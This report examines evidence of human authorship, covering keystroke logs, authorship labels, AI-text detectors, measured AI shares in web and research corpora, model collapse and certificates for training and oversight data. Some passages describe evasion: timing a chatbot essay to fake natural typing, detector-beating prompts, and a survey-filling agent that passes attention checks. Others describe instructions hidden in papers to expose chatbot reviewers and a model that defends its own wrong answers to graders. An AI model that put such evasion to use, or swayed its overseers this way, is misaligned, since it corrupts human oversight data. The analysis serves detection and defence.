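Condrey argues that this signal is hard to fake because a forger would have to get the timing right for letters, clauses and the whole document at once, which no current attack does. Faking it may soon become easier. A language model calculates how unexpected each word is in normal operation, so a program could show the teacher a chatbot's essay word by word and delay the unexpected ones. She would then pause in roughly the right places without having composed anything.

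As a further defence, the zero-knowledge design checks for the deletions and rearrangements that copying lacks. Condrey reports that this check wrongly rejects 4.1% of genuine writers and accepts 6.3% of plain copyists, so a genuine writer would be about 15 times as likely to pass as a plain copyist. These figures need checking, because Condrey attributes them to the ScholaWrite data and says it covers 143 students, whereas Le and colleagues recorded ten, all working on their own papers. The check requires the writer to disclose some statistics about her edits, and Condrey accepts that it fails if she mixes her own writing with pasted AI passages.

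It is much easier to detect that someone pasted in a whole essay than to tell how much AI help a writer accepted. *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?* (Davalos and Zhang, 2026) compared 1,447 real writing sessions, most of them with AI suggestions, with 400 simulated sessions in which someone pasted nearly the whole text and then edited it lightly. The classifier recognised almost all the simulated sessions and misjudged only one real session, but it was poor at distinguishing writers who accepted many AI suggestions from those who accepted few or none. In the real sessions, 93% of the characters that the AI inserted remained in the final text.

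Davalos and Zhang think it is right that ordinary AI help goes unflagged, since many teachers allow it, but a buyer of human wording would want to know about it. Davalos and Zhang also acknowledge that someone could entirely evade a method based on timing by retyping AI text at a natural pace.

Supervised writing is a better safeguard against copying because the supervisor controls what the writer can see. If the supervisor announces the topic on arrival and allows no phone or internet connection, the writer has no chatbot essay to copy and can't have memorised one on that topic. The evidence then depends on the supervisor's honesty and attention. Supervision is practical for a few hundred short essays, but not for a novel that takes three years to write.

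### Privacy, disability and the burden on honest writers

Typing data can reveal personal information about the writer as well as how she produced the text. Condrey cites an experiment that identified emotional states from keystrokes with 77% to 88% accuracy, and argues that typing patterns belong to the most strictly protected category of data under EU law. A zero-knowledge proof would keep this information from the buyer, but the writer would still have to let a program monitor her typing. The design also assumes that institutions will require the proof, and it treats a writer who declines as having failed.

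Many honest writers would produce unusual logs. Condrey lists people with motor impairments, people who use screen readers or control a computer with their eyes, children, older people and people writing in a second language. Someone who dictates a first draft produces no keystrokes for it. Wider limits would exclude fewer of these writers but accept more forgeries. In Condrey's simulations, going from two to four standard deviations reduced accuracy from 96.1% to 91.5%.

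A log can also look suspicious for ordinary reasons. A writer may draft in another program, resume work she did offline, or paste in a template from her teacher. Davalos and Zhang would therefore tell students in advance what the software records and show them the same timeline the instructor sees. They would use a flag only to start a conversation, and would measure false positives in different groups before using the system. A buyer could follow the same rules, but a writer who didn't know she would need a log couldn't produce one afterwards.

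### Labels based on an author's word

Most publishing labels require much less evidence. To use the Human Authored mark in the United States, an author signs a licence agreement for each book, promising that people wrote all but a very small amount of the text. The Authors Guild verifies the author's identity but doesn't vet the book, according to its *Human Authored FAQ*. Literary Hub's *The Authors Guild is allowing more writers to certify their books* reports that more than 3,000 authors had certified 5,000 titles by March 2026.

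When the scheme began in January 2025, the Authors Guild's *AG Launches Human Authored Certification to Preserve Authenticity in Literature* allowed authors to use AI for research and brainstorming. The current rules allow brainstorming and outlining only "at a very high level" and treat AI-developed characters and plots as outside the spirit of the mark, even if the final text contains no AI-generated sentences.

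The British and Canadian versions are more permissive, so the same words on two covers can stand for different rules. According to the law firm Wiggin's *AI and Copyright*, the British scheme also relies on a signed declaration and permits using AI for brainstorming and research. Dillon's *Human Authored* (2026) reports that more than 1,400 authors had joined it within six months. The Writers' Union of Canada's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a scheme launched in November 2026, which permits using AI for outlining and anything else that doesn't generate text.

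Some other labels do involve examining the work or its history. The table includes Created by Humans, a licensing platform that supplies books to AI companies. Publishers Weekly's *Created by Humans Launches AI Rights Platform for Authors* (2025) quotes the platform as promising these companies that people created all the content. The entry for Books by People comes from the organization's own *Defending Organic Literature in an AI World*.

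| Label | What the applicant supplies | What the organiser checks |
|---|---|---|
| Human Authored (US) | A signed licence for each book | The author's identity |
| Created by Humans | A ticked box stating that no AI created any of the text | The author's identity |
| ProudlyHuman | A declaration of no more than minimal AI use | Email and phone number; the text, with several detectors and a human reviewer in unclear cases |
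| Verify My Writing | The text | Pangram's score, which must be at least 95 out of 100 |
| Books by People | A publisher's registration of the book | Accounts of how the book was created, its manuscript history and "signature analysis" |

Labels that rely on detectors have the same weaknesses as the detectors. The Reuters Institute describes a test in which Alexios Mantzarlis, a specialist in digital deception, wrote prompts to exploit the weak points of the detector Pangram, such as rhyme and archaic language. Pangram classified 86% of the 588 resulting AI texts as human-written. A manuscript's history would be harder to fake, but only if someone independent had kept the record.

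The publishing commentator Jane Friedman objects that certification without independent verification "is not meaningful". She worries less about scammers than about established authors who understate their AI use or think their own use is acceptable. After talking to small presses, she guessed that a quarter to half of nonfiction works might soon contain some AI text. She also sees no evidence that readers value the labels.

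Mary Rasenberger, the Guild's chief executive, replied that no detector is accurate enough for the Guild's purposes. She thinks most authors are honest and that few would risk hundreds of thousands of dollars in liability for an optional label. An author who lies breaches the licence, infringes the trademark and may commit consumer fraud. The Guild adds that publishers already rely on authors' contractual promises that their work is original. John Degen, an organiser of the Canadian scheme, is impatient with demands for absolute proof in *What “Human Authored” Means… to Humans* (Degen, 2026).

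Friedman is right that the mark is weak evidence about any particular text. A large penalty deters people only if they expect to be caught, and the Guild relies on monitoring and reports from the public. But the promise is still useful because it identifies a person who is legally responsible if evidence of AI use turns up later. Rasenberger's argument also works better for a voluntary book label than for training data, because a novelist who used AI can leave the mark off, while a seller of training data who admits using it may lose the sale.

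### Credentials that prove a unique person

A personhood credential is meant to show that a real person is behind an account and that she hasn't already registered under another name. An issuer might check her passport or scan her iris, then give her one credential. She can use a zero-knowledge proof to show a website that she holds a valid credential without revealing which one. To stop her from opening a second account, the website can also require a code that is always the same for her on that site but can't be linked to her accounts elsewhere.

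This would make it harder for the broker to invent a thousand schoolteachers, because he would need a thousand real people or their credentials. But it would not affect what those people submit. The teacher could prove that she is a unique person and then paste in a chatbot's essay, or lend the broker her account to do the same.

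## Measured AI text in training corpora and human feedback

Developers train language models on text from billions of web pages. Almost none of it comes with drafts, a keystroke log or a signed statement of authorship, so nobody can establish who wrote each page. Researchers can still estimate what share of a large collection contains AI text, either by running a detector on each document or by tracking how often certain words appear.

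### Counting flagged documents

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, tested 10,000 English-language pages drawn at random from Common Crawl's July 2026 collection. Open Pangram, a freely available detector related to the commercial Pangram detector, flagged 10% of them.

That 10% isn't the share of pages with AI text, because the detector misses some AI pages and flags some human ones. If θ is the true share, s the share of AI pages that the detector catches and f its false positive rate, the flagged share q is

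q = θs + (1 − θ)f

Solving for the true share gives

θ = (q − f) / (s − f)

Open Pangram also flagged around 1% of pages collected before ChatGPT, when there was very little AI text, so its false positive rate, f, is about 0.01. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), it caught 72% of the AI texts in one English benchmark. If it did equally well on Pew's pages, the true share would be 0.09 / 0.71, or about 13%. If it caught only half of the AI pages, the true share would be about 18%. False positives inflate the flagged share, especially when AI text is rare.

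### Counting words

The other method estimates AI use across a whole collection without classifying individual texts. Chatbots overuse certain ordinary words, so these words become more common in a collection when many of its writers start using chatbots. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, applied this method to 1.19 million open-access papers.

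The word "these" appeared in 50% of the abstracts from December 2025. If the trend of 2018 to 2022 had continued, it would have appeared in 33%. Let β be the share of abstracts that a model helped to write, p_H the share of purely human abstracts that contain the word, and p_L the share of AI-assisted abstracts that contain it. Then

β = (q − p_H) / (p_L − p_H)

This is the detector formula with a word in place of the detector. p_L is unknown but can't be more than 1, and setting it to 1 gives the lowest possible β. For "these", the lowest β is 0.17 / 0.67, so a model helped with at least 25% of the abstracts.

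The true share may be much higher, because many AI-assisted abstracts don't contain "these". Holzwarth and colleagues therefore counted texts that contain at least one word from a set. With a well-chosen set, nearly every AI-assisted text contains one of the words, so p_L is close to 1 and the minimum becomes a reasonable estimate. They tried many sets, discarded those with large statistical errors, and kept the one with the highest minimum. In simulations the result was within two percentage points of the true share. But the simulations can't test the main assumption, that human vocabulary would have continued its earlier trend. That assumption could fail if people pick up words like "delve" from chatbots, or avoid them for fear of sounding like a chatbot.

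Some researchers estimate p_L directly by having a model write sample texts, so their results depend on the model and the prompts. Holzwarth and colleagues cite two such studies of the same kind of computer science abstracts from early 2024, which produced estimates of 35% and 18%.

In *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, Elazar and Antoniak (2026) used both Pangram and the word method on abstracts from arXiv, a server for unreviewed papers. Pangram flagged none of the computer science abstracts from 2020 to 2022. The word method attributed 13.1% of review articles and 1.9% of other papers from those years to language models, although hardly anyone was writing abstracts with them yet. They used these false positives to correct the estimates for later years.

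### Recent estimates

Other measurements cover new websites, newspapers and peer reviews. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) sampled newly published websites from the Internet Archive for *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* is an audit partly by staff of Pangram Labs, which makes the detector used in it. Pangram Labs also screened the peer reviews for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, and *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (2026) cites the company's figures.

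| Study | Sample and period | Instrument | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | 10,000 English web pages, July 2026 | Open Pangram, uncorrected | 10% |
| Visokay and colleagues | 5.1 million web pages in all languages, 2019 to August 2026 | Open Pangram and Binoculars, corrected for error | 23.6% in August 2026 |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites, August 2022 to May 2025 | Pangram | About 35% by mid-2025 |
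| Newspaper audit | 186,507 articles from 1,528 US newspapers, June to September 2025 | Pangram | 9.1% |
| Elazar and Antoniak | Computer science abstracts, up to 500 a month, 2025 | Pangram; corrected word method | Reviews 43.3%; 28.2%. Other papers 23.3%; 18.9% |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | 1.19 million biomedical papers, 2017 to 2025 | Word method | 89% in December 2025 |
| Pangram Labs | 75,800 peer reviews for ICLR 2026 | Pangram | 21% wholly AI-generated |

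The web figures differ partly because a crawl contains many pages written before chatbots existed. When Bestvater and colleagues looked only at pages dated after ChatGPT's release, the flagged share rose to 35%, the same as for new websites. This match is limited evidence because only 10% to 15% of the pages carry a date, and those may not be typical.

The gap between the two large crawl studies is harder to explain. For English-only pages, Visokay and colleagues estimate that 32.8% are AI-generated, more than three times Pew's figure from a month earlier, using the same main detector. They left out pages with under 500 characters of text, which removed 42% of all captures, and corrected for AI pages that the detectors missed. They calculate that without the text screen, Open Pangram would flag 13% to 19% of all English captures, still above Pew's 10%. Their threshold also seems to have been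 looser, since it flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022.

Their statistical interval, 22.9% to 24.4%, makes the estimate look more certain than it is. It assumes that the detectors' accuracy changed only once, after 2021. If accuracy never changed, the estimate is 27.7%. When Visokay and colleagues let accuracy change gradually in a pilot on part of the data, the final share ranged from 9% to 22%. An increase in flags can come from more AI text or from the detector mistaking more human writing for AI, and the flags alone can't distinguish the two. The second detector was little help because it agreed with only 8% to 13% of Open Pangram's recent flags.

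Differences between types of website are more certain than the overall share of AI text on the web. In August 2026, the estimated share was 11.6% for the few hundred sites most central in the web's network of links and 27.5% for the least central. It was about 6% on .gov and .edu sites and 29.5% on .com sites. A developer who collects from well-connected institutional sites will therefore get less AI text, but still some. Among newspapers, Pangram flagged 1.7% of articles in those with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% in smaller ones. A buyer couldn't rely on disclosure to find these articles, because only seven of the 200 flagged articles that the auditors checked by hand mentioned AI.

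The 89% estimate for biomedical papers counts any paper that a model helped write or edit, even in part. When Holzwarth and colleagues took one random 255-word passage from each paper, the estimate for December 2025 was 40%. It was 68% for passages from discussion sections and 32% for passages from methods sections. The 40% estimate is more useful for someone assembling a training corpus, though it still includes human sentences that a model only polished. For all of 2025, the estimate for full papers was 37% in mainly English-speaking countries and 72% elsewhere. A filter that removed every AI-assisted paper would therefore remove mostly the work of people writing in a second language.

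Older figures for science, which people still quote, are much lower. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) put the share for papers published in 2024 at around 10%, perhaps slightly more. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate 52% for the same year. Much of the difference arises because earlier studies measured only the rise in a word's frequency, which gives a minimum estimate.

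### AI in peer review, crowd work and surveys

Conferences ask for peer reviews to get a person's judgement. Pangram classed 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews as wholly AI-generated, and more than half showed at least some AI involvement. The share with some AI involvement was 15.8% for ICLR 2024, though that figure came from a different detector.

The organisers of ICML 2026, another machine-learning conference, used a detection method that doesn't depend on style. They hid instructions in the submitted papers so that a chatbot asked to review one would leave a recognisable trace in the review. According to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), this exposed several hundred reviews that broke one of the conference's rules. That count is a minimum, since a reviewer who notices the trace can delete it.

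Researchers and AI developers also buy judgements from crowd workers, who do small tasks online for pay. In 2023 Veniamin Veselovsky, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts. They estimated from keystroke records and a classifier that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. The estimate is based on 46 summaries and a task that chatbots do especially well, so it does not measure crowd work in general.

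A follow-up by Veselovsky and colleagues found that about 30% of workers used a language model on a summarising task. Asking workers not to use one and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut this by about half. However, when workers were asked not to use a model, their summaries contained fewer of the essential keywords. In a 2025 study by Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero, about a third of participants from the survey platform Prolific said they had used a language model to help answer open-ended survey questions, and others presumably had but didn't admit it.

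Survey takers can now have an AI agent complete the whole questionnaire. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built one that answers in keeping with a consistent persona. In his 2025 paper, it passed 99.8% of standard attention checks, the trick questions meant to catch bots and careless people. It cost about five cents per completed survey, far less than participants typically earn. Westwood didn't measure how many respondents in real surveys are agents.

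Much less public evidence exists on the annotators who supply preference labels. These people choose the better of two answers from a model, and developers train the model to produce answers like the chosen ones. Neither instrument for measuring AI text works on these labels, because they contain no text. An annotator who asks a chatbot which answer is better can submit the same label as one who reads both carefully.

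Even a modest share of chatbot-written labels could change what a model learns. Suppose people prefer a blunt answer to a flattering one 60% of the time, and a chatbot prefers the blunt one 30% of the time. If a third of the labels secretly come from the chatbot, the blunt answer wins (2/3 × 60%) + (1/3 × 30%) = 50% of the comparisons, and the human preference disappears from the data. Hiring more annotators who use the chatbot just as often won't bring it back. These numbers are invented, but models do judge differently from people. *Local AI pre-screening* cites an analysis of 11,000 AI-generated reviews in which the ratings were more positive than human ones and varied less. The problem is worse when the labels are meant to check a model's behaviour, because the developer may think people approved an answer when only another model did.

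### What happens when models train on model output

Training on AI text can also make a model lose rare information. Suppose one beekeeping essay in 1,000 describes an unusual local way of catching swarms. A random sample of 1,000 essays has a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of not including the method. If a model learns only from a sample without it and then writes all the essays used to train the next model, the method is permanently lost. Common subjects remain, so the range of the writing narrows with each generation.

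Ilia Shumailov and colleagues named this "model collapse" and demonstrated it in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a small language model further on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a new data set of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. Later models predicted real text less well. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. When the researchers kept 10% of the original data in every generation, performance fell only slightly.

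Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in the same year that the main experiment threw away nearly everything people had written, which isn't how the web works. Old pages mostly stay online while new ones join them. They compared replacing the data in each generation with accumulating it. For linear regression, a simple statistical model, they could calculate the results exactly. If E is the error of the first model, which learns from real data, then after n generations

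replacing: error = n × E

accumulating: error ≤ (π²/6) × E ≈ 1.64 × E

If each generation's new data replaces the old, every generation adds the same amount of noise, and after ten generations the squared error is ten times the original. If the new data is added to the old instead, the newest batch in generation k is only 1/k of the total, so its contribution to the squared error shrinks roughly as 1/k². Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, the error after ten generations is still less than twice the original. Small language models trained on children's stories behaved similarly, as did models of images and molecules.

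This is a good answer to the prediction of inevitable collapse, but it assumes that each new model trains on everything collected so far. Joshua Kazdan and colleagues tested a case in between, where data accumulates but each model trains on a sample of fixed size. Performance declined slowly instead of collapsing. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues found, again in regression, that even 1% of synthetic data could stop a model from improving as its training set grew. They call this collapse too, although nothing gets worse from one generation to the next, so the dispute is partly about what "collapse" means.

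Experiments closer to real practice are more encouraging. In 2025 Feiyang Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 language models on different mixtures of text. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third AI-rephrased web text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same accuracy five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary web text alone. Models trained only on AI-written textbooks did worse on many kinds of text. None of these experiments reproduces today's web, where many models train on one another's output, and Dolezal and colleagues say it is still unknown whether collapse occurs in such a mixture. They found that AI websites were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other sites were, but found no significant evidence that AI text had made the web less accurate.

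### Does quality matter more than origin?

Many developers would say, with a strong case, that they need good text and that its author is irrelevant. A correct AI explanation of how to treat mites teaches a model more than a human advertisement for a miracle cure. Developers deliberately train on AI-written programs that pass their tests and on proofs that a checker has accepted. The test or checker adds information that the model didn't have. Experiments that feed a model's raw output back to it lack this added information. Some developers also deliberately use preference labels from an AI model that has been given published rules.

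For general training text, this view is probably mostly right. But a quality filter scores each document separately, so it can miss a lack of variety across the whole collection. A thousand beekeeping essays could all be excellent without any of them mentioning the local way of catching swarms. The argument also fails when the data is meant to record what people think or how they write. For example, a chatbot's answer to an opinion poll is worthless to the pollster, however articulate and well reasoned it is.

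In September 2024, Robyn Speer announced that she would stop updating wordfreq, a free database of how often people use words in more than 40 languages, compiled from sources such as Wikipedia, subtitles, news, books and social media. She said that generative AI had polluted the data, giving "delve" as an example, and that nobody had reliable information about how people had used language since 2021. Another reason was that Twitter and Reddit had closed off their data. Filtering for quality would not have solved the AI problem, because well-written AI text distorts the counts as much as bad AI text does. The old data still shows how people used words before chatbots, but not which new words they have adopted since. The method of estimating AI use from word frequencies has a similar problem, because a trend from 2018 to 2022 becomes a poorer guide to human writing every year.

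## Designing a certificate of human origin for training and oversight data

A developer who wants human wording, or human judgements that no model has influenced, needs different evidence depending on the age of the text. If an archive recorded an English essay in 2015, a person almost certainly composed it, so a certificate only has to prove the date. For an essay from last month, the certificate has to cover how the author worked.

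### How safe is a date cut-off?

A date cut-off works because machine-written prose used to be rare. If machines produced 0.5% of a collection from 2018, there is a 99.5% chance that a person wrote a text picked from it at random. But programs were producing text long before ChatGPT, and in some languages they produced a lot of it.

Most of that text was machine translation, which has been free online since 1997. *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2024) used web crawls from December 2017 to February 2020 to find sentences in 90 languages that were translations of one another. The more languages a sentence appeared in, the worse the translations were, which suggests that machines had made them. Translated sentences in the ten languages with the most text appeared in an average of 4.0 languages, compared with 8.6 for the ten languages with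 the least. Thompson and colleagues conclude that machine translation makes up a large fraction of all web text in the smaller languages. Much of it seems to have started as low-quality English articles published for advertising revenue.

English text is much less likely to be machine-translated. Only 9.4% of unique English sentences had a translation, and many of those were presumably the originals. But some English sources are exceptions, including Google Patents, the largest source in C4, a training corpus from a 2019 crawl. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) reports that more than a tenth of the patents in C4 came from offices that require a language other than English, and Google translates such patents by machine.

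Spam programs were a smaller problem. The best known is SCIgen, which has generated nonsense computer science papers since 2005. *Automated scholarly paper review* (2021) cites a 2013 count of 85 published SCIgen papers. *Tortured phrases* (2021), an investigation of suspicious wording in journals, ran French texts through a GPT-2 detector before and after machine translation into English. The detector clearly marked the translations as fake, so a detector may also help remove machine translations from an old corpus.

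OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, published the full model that November, and gave the first outside users access to GPT-3 in June 2020. Nobody has a reliable count of what people published with these models. Even if every page from before ChatGPT that Pew's detector flagged was AI-written, the AI share was at most about 1.4%, allowing for AI text the detector misses. This upper limit is uncertain because a detector built for recent models may miss the output of older ones.

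A cautious buyer of English text would therefore set the cut-off at the end of 2018 and remove translated sites. For languages with little text online, a cut-off after the late 1990s is safe only with a separate check for machine translation.

If a blogger posted a beekeeping guide in 2012 and had a chatbot rewrite it in 2024, the live page may still be dated 2012, so the buyer should take the text from a copy archived in 2012.

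### Existing collections of older text

Steel made before the first nuclear explosions in 1945 contains less radioactive contamination than later steel, and makers of sensitive radiation detectors used to seek it out. The programmer John Graham-Cumming borrowed the idea for lowbackgroundsteel.ai, a website he started in 2023 that lists collections from before the spread of AI text, including a Wikipedia copy from August 2022 and an archive of program code from 2020. The site does not certify individual texts. A strict buyer would reject the Wikipedia copy because it was made after GPT-3's release.

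A public dataset from August 2026 gives each of 5,034 arXiv abstracts a date by which it existed and a probability of human origin. For a 2017 abstract on quantum computing, the probability is 99.5%, with a 90% range from 85% to 99.7%. The range is wide because arXiv is the only institution attesting to the date. The dataset counts independent institutions rather than copies, so twenty captures by one archive would count once. It marks texts with too little evidence as unknown, not as AI-generated.

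These are sensible rules for a certificate, but the 99.5% figure is less certain than it looks. It depends on an assumption that machines wrote about 0.4% of text in 2017, a share the dataset's maker did not measure.

### How later text gets into old collections

Some researchers train language models only on text from before a chosen year, to study what people of the time could have foreseen. Later text would spoil these experiments, so the researchers have searched hard for it in their training data.

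In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 54 billion tokens of English text dated 1700 to 1913, but it gave correct answers about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced both answers to periodicals. A library catalogue may date a periodical by the year the series began, so a volume from the 1960s could pass a filter for 1913.

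A worse case comes from classical Chinese, where digital collections seldom record when a book was written. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) first dated each book by the first dynasty name in its opening lines. This put the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. The resulting model was supposed to have no information from after 1840, but it continued a list of emperors' reign names with reigns that began in 1851 and later.

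Liu then had a language model classify the books from their titles and opening characters, and deleted paragraphs that contained late names or modern publishing terms. Nearly all of those terms disappeared from the corpus, which showed only that the deletion had worked. A second search for other signs of late text found at least four entire books from after 1840 and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor.

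Tests of the finished model did not reveal these leftovers. Liu measured how unpredictable accounts of different years were to the model, compared with a modern model. The ratio was 38% higher for events after 1840 than for events up to 1820, as one would expect from a proper cut-off. Luo and colleagues found a similar limit with factual questions. One version of their model answered 0.1% of questions about later events fully correctly, but only 6.2% of questions about events within its period. A model that fails most questions about its own period could also fail questions about later events, even if its training data contained a lot of later text. An auditor therefore has to examine the corpus as well as the model.

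*Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) assembled 294,369 Polish documents from 1800 to 1918 and searched them for modern words, publishers' notices and late dates. Many apparent anachronisms did not indicate later text. For example, a 1908 loan had repayments until 1968, and scanning software had misread 1289 as 1989. A separate check of where 3,978 documents came from found 13 scans from a lending library of modern editions, none of which the catalogue's date field had flagged. Kocur estimates that the later text remaining from one of the two sources makes up between 0.04% and 0.38% of the corpus. The main cause is later translations of older works.

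The same checks would work for a cut-off at the end of 2018. The name "COVID-19" dates from February 2020, so any document that contains it is from after the cut-off, even if its metadata gives an earlier date. The auditor should keep some such test words secret from whoever cleans the corpus.

### What old text leaves out

A corpus with a cut-off date can be written entirely by humans and still misrepresent human writing. According to Underwood and colleagues, the supply of usable English text peaks just before 1931, because texts from before that year are out of copyright. Harvard's library supplied nearly 98% of the corpus that Luo and colleagues built, and its books are mostly American. Kocur warns that the Polish models repeat antisemitic statements from their sources. In a sample of the Polish scans, 45% of the passages were too damaged to correct by hand.

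The period a model's training text comes from also affects what the model can do. Luo and colleagues tested their model on questions about how everyday situations continue, then tested it again with the questions set before 1800. Its score rose from 36% to 40%, while the score of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66% to 54%.

A 2018 cut-off distorts a corpus far less than a 1913 one, but the corpus would still contain nothing about the pandemic or any later law, product or slang, and it becomes more dated every year. Web archives also favour English and long-lived institutional sites. Old text can supply much of a corpus, but a developer who wants to know how people write or what they think now has to collect new text.

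### Three ways to collect new text

Filtering with a detector is the cheapest option. If 200 of 1,000 texts are AI-written, a detector that misses 5% of AI text and wrongly discards 1% of human text keeps 10 AI texts and 792 human ones, so 1.25% of what remains is AI-written. If the detector misses 40% of AI text instead, it keeps 80 AI texts and the share rises to about 9%. Detectors have missed more than 40% of the text from some new models.

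A buyer can also score a collection as a whole. In *SynthSentry*, Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026) compare its vocabulary, rare phrases and predictability with those of a sample from before AI text was common. In small experiments, the score ranked collections by how much AI text they contained, but users who removed more than the true AI share risked discarding good text. Myakala and colleagues assume that nobody is trying to hide AI text, so the method suits a web crawl better than a delivery from a broker. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) proposes a gentler approach, using detectors' confidence scores to set how often each text is sampled for training.

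The second way is to have writers sign a declaration and keep a log of their work. This costs little, but a writer can still copy a chatbot's essay from her phone.

Supervised writing is the only one of the three that gives strong evidence against copying, but it is expensive. If writers earn $25 an hour and each write one 500-word essay an hour, and a supervisor earning $30 an hour watches 20 of them, a million essays cost $26.5 million. Running a detector on them at two cents each costs $20,000. The essays would contain about 670 million tokens. At the same cost per token, a corpus the size of Luo and colleagues', which is small for a language model, would cost more than $2 billion.

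(These wages are invented, but even much lower ones would not make supervision affordable for a whole corpus.)

Supervision makes more sense for small, important collections. One of its best uses would be testing the other methods. Detectors' false positive rates have mostly been measured on text written before chatbots, and people may since have picked up chatbots' habits. Running a detector on a few thousand essays written under supervision this year would show how often it wrongly flags people who write today.

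### What an audit can establish

An auditor can check a random sample instead of the whole collection. If a share p of the texts is AI-written, the chance that 300 random texts include none is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If 1% of the texts in a dataset were AI-written, a random sample of 300 would contain none of them about 5% of the time. An auditor who finds no AI text in such a sample can therefore say with 95% confidence that the share is below about 1%. To lower that limit to 0.1%, she would need to sample about 3,000 texts.

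The calculation assumes that she recognises every AI text in the sample. If she catches only 60% of them, the limit rises to about 1.7%. The result is worthless if she uses the same detector that filtered the collection. In the example where 9% of the remaining texts were AI-written, a sample of 300 would contain more than 25 AI texts, and the detector would pass every one again.

She needs evidence that the filter didn't use, such as drafts, interviews with the writers or unannounced supervised sessions. She can also measure her own miss rate by having a colleague plant AI texts in the sample. The panel of experienced readers in the experiment by Russell and colleagues would cost about $3,000 for 300 texts, but they earned their near-perfect record on text from 2024 and early 2025 models.

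An auditor who draws only one sample from the whole collection may also miss a dishonest seller. A seller who supplied 1% of the texts, all written by a chatbot, would have a 5% chance of not appearing in the sample. If one or two of her texts did appear, they would look like isolated lapses. The auditor should sample each large seller separately.

### Why oversight data needs independent judgement

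Besides preference labels, developers buy experts' grades of a model's work and human baselines, which are the results of people who take the same tests as a model. In each case the developer is buying a judgement, and it doesn't matter much who wrote the words. If a doctor decides for herself that a diagnosis is wrong and has a chatbot correct the grammar of her explanation, her grade is still useful. Her grade is not an independent check if she asks the chatbot for a verdict and puts it in her own words.

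Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 10% of the time, and graders who judge for themselves miss 10% of those errors. Then 1% of all answers are wrong and approved. Now suppose a third of the graders ask the same model for its opinion, and it always defends its answer, so they approve every wrong one. Graders then miss 40% of errors overall, and the share of answers that are wrong and approved rises to 4%, but the developer sees only a higher approval rate.

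A human baseline has the same weakness. If participants secretly use a chatbot, the developer ends up comparing one model with another.

The problem also arises when researchers openly use a model as a judge. For their history test, Luo and colleagues kept only the questions that a Gemini model answered correctly, then used the same model to grade the other models. They acknowledge that this biases the results towards events the modern model knows. Underwood and colleagues used Claude models to judge answers about the past, and asked six people to rank pairs of answers to check the rankings. That check is informative only if the six people did not consult Claude.

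Each judgement should therefore come with a record of what the person had seen beforehand. Some work is too long or too technical for graders to check alone, so a developer may have good reasons to give them AI help. Graders who get this help should record a first verdict before seeing the model's, and the developer should keep both. For the most important checks, people should work under supervision and without a chatbot.

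Hidden test items can help detect remote annotators who use a model to do their work. The developer mixes in questions that current models get wrong and competent people usually get right. An annotator who repeatedly makes the same mistakes as a model has probably been using one. The developer should first try the items on supervised people to find out how often honest annotators make these mistakes, and would have to replace the items as models improve.

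### Which methods support which claims

Each rating below applies only if the examiner has the file, paper or record that the method needs. In the last column, the ratings for old text apply only if machine translation has also been ruled out.

| Method | Latest possible date | Earliest possible date | Integrity | AI involvement | Human composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive custody | Strong, from receipt | None | Strong, from receipt | None | Strong if received before the cut-off |
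| Anachronisms in the text or file | None | Strong | Some | Rarely, from leftover chatbot remarks | None |
| Ink tests | None | Some, if the ink is fresh | Some, for later additions | None | None |
| Style comparison | None | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| AI-text detector | None | Some, if flagged | None | Strong if flagged | Weak if passed |
| Watermark test | None | Strong if found | None | Strong if found | Very weak if absent |
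| Trusted timestamp | Strong | None | Strong | None | Strong if before the cut-off |
| Web archive capture | Strong | None | Good, from capture | None | Strong if before the cut-off |
| C2PA record | Only with a timestamp | None | Strong while attached | Good if it reports AI use | The signer's word |
| Process log | Only with a timestamp | Weak | Good if signed | Good for tools inside the editor | Moderate |
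| Supervised session | Strong with a timestamp | Strong if the topic is a surprise | Strong with a hash | Strong | Strong |
| Signed declaration | The writer's word | The writer's word | None | The writer's word | The writer's word |

One strong date can support the whole claim that an old text is of human origin. Supervision is the only evidence for new text rated "strong" in the last column, and the supervised essay still needs a hash and a timestamp so that nobody can swap it for another later.

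### What the certificate should state

A seal that says "human" would hide the differences between these kinds of evidence. A credible certificate would state:

- the hash of the exact text, its language, and whether it is an original or a translation;
- the latest possible date, with the number of independent institutions that support it;
- who claims to have written the text, and how the issuer checked that person's identity;
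- any use of AI for ideas, structure, wording and revision, with "unknown" as a permitted answer for each;
- the kind of evidence behind each statement, and the error rate of any test, with the models and languages in which someone measured it;
- for a judgement, what the person had seen before giving it.

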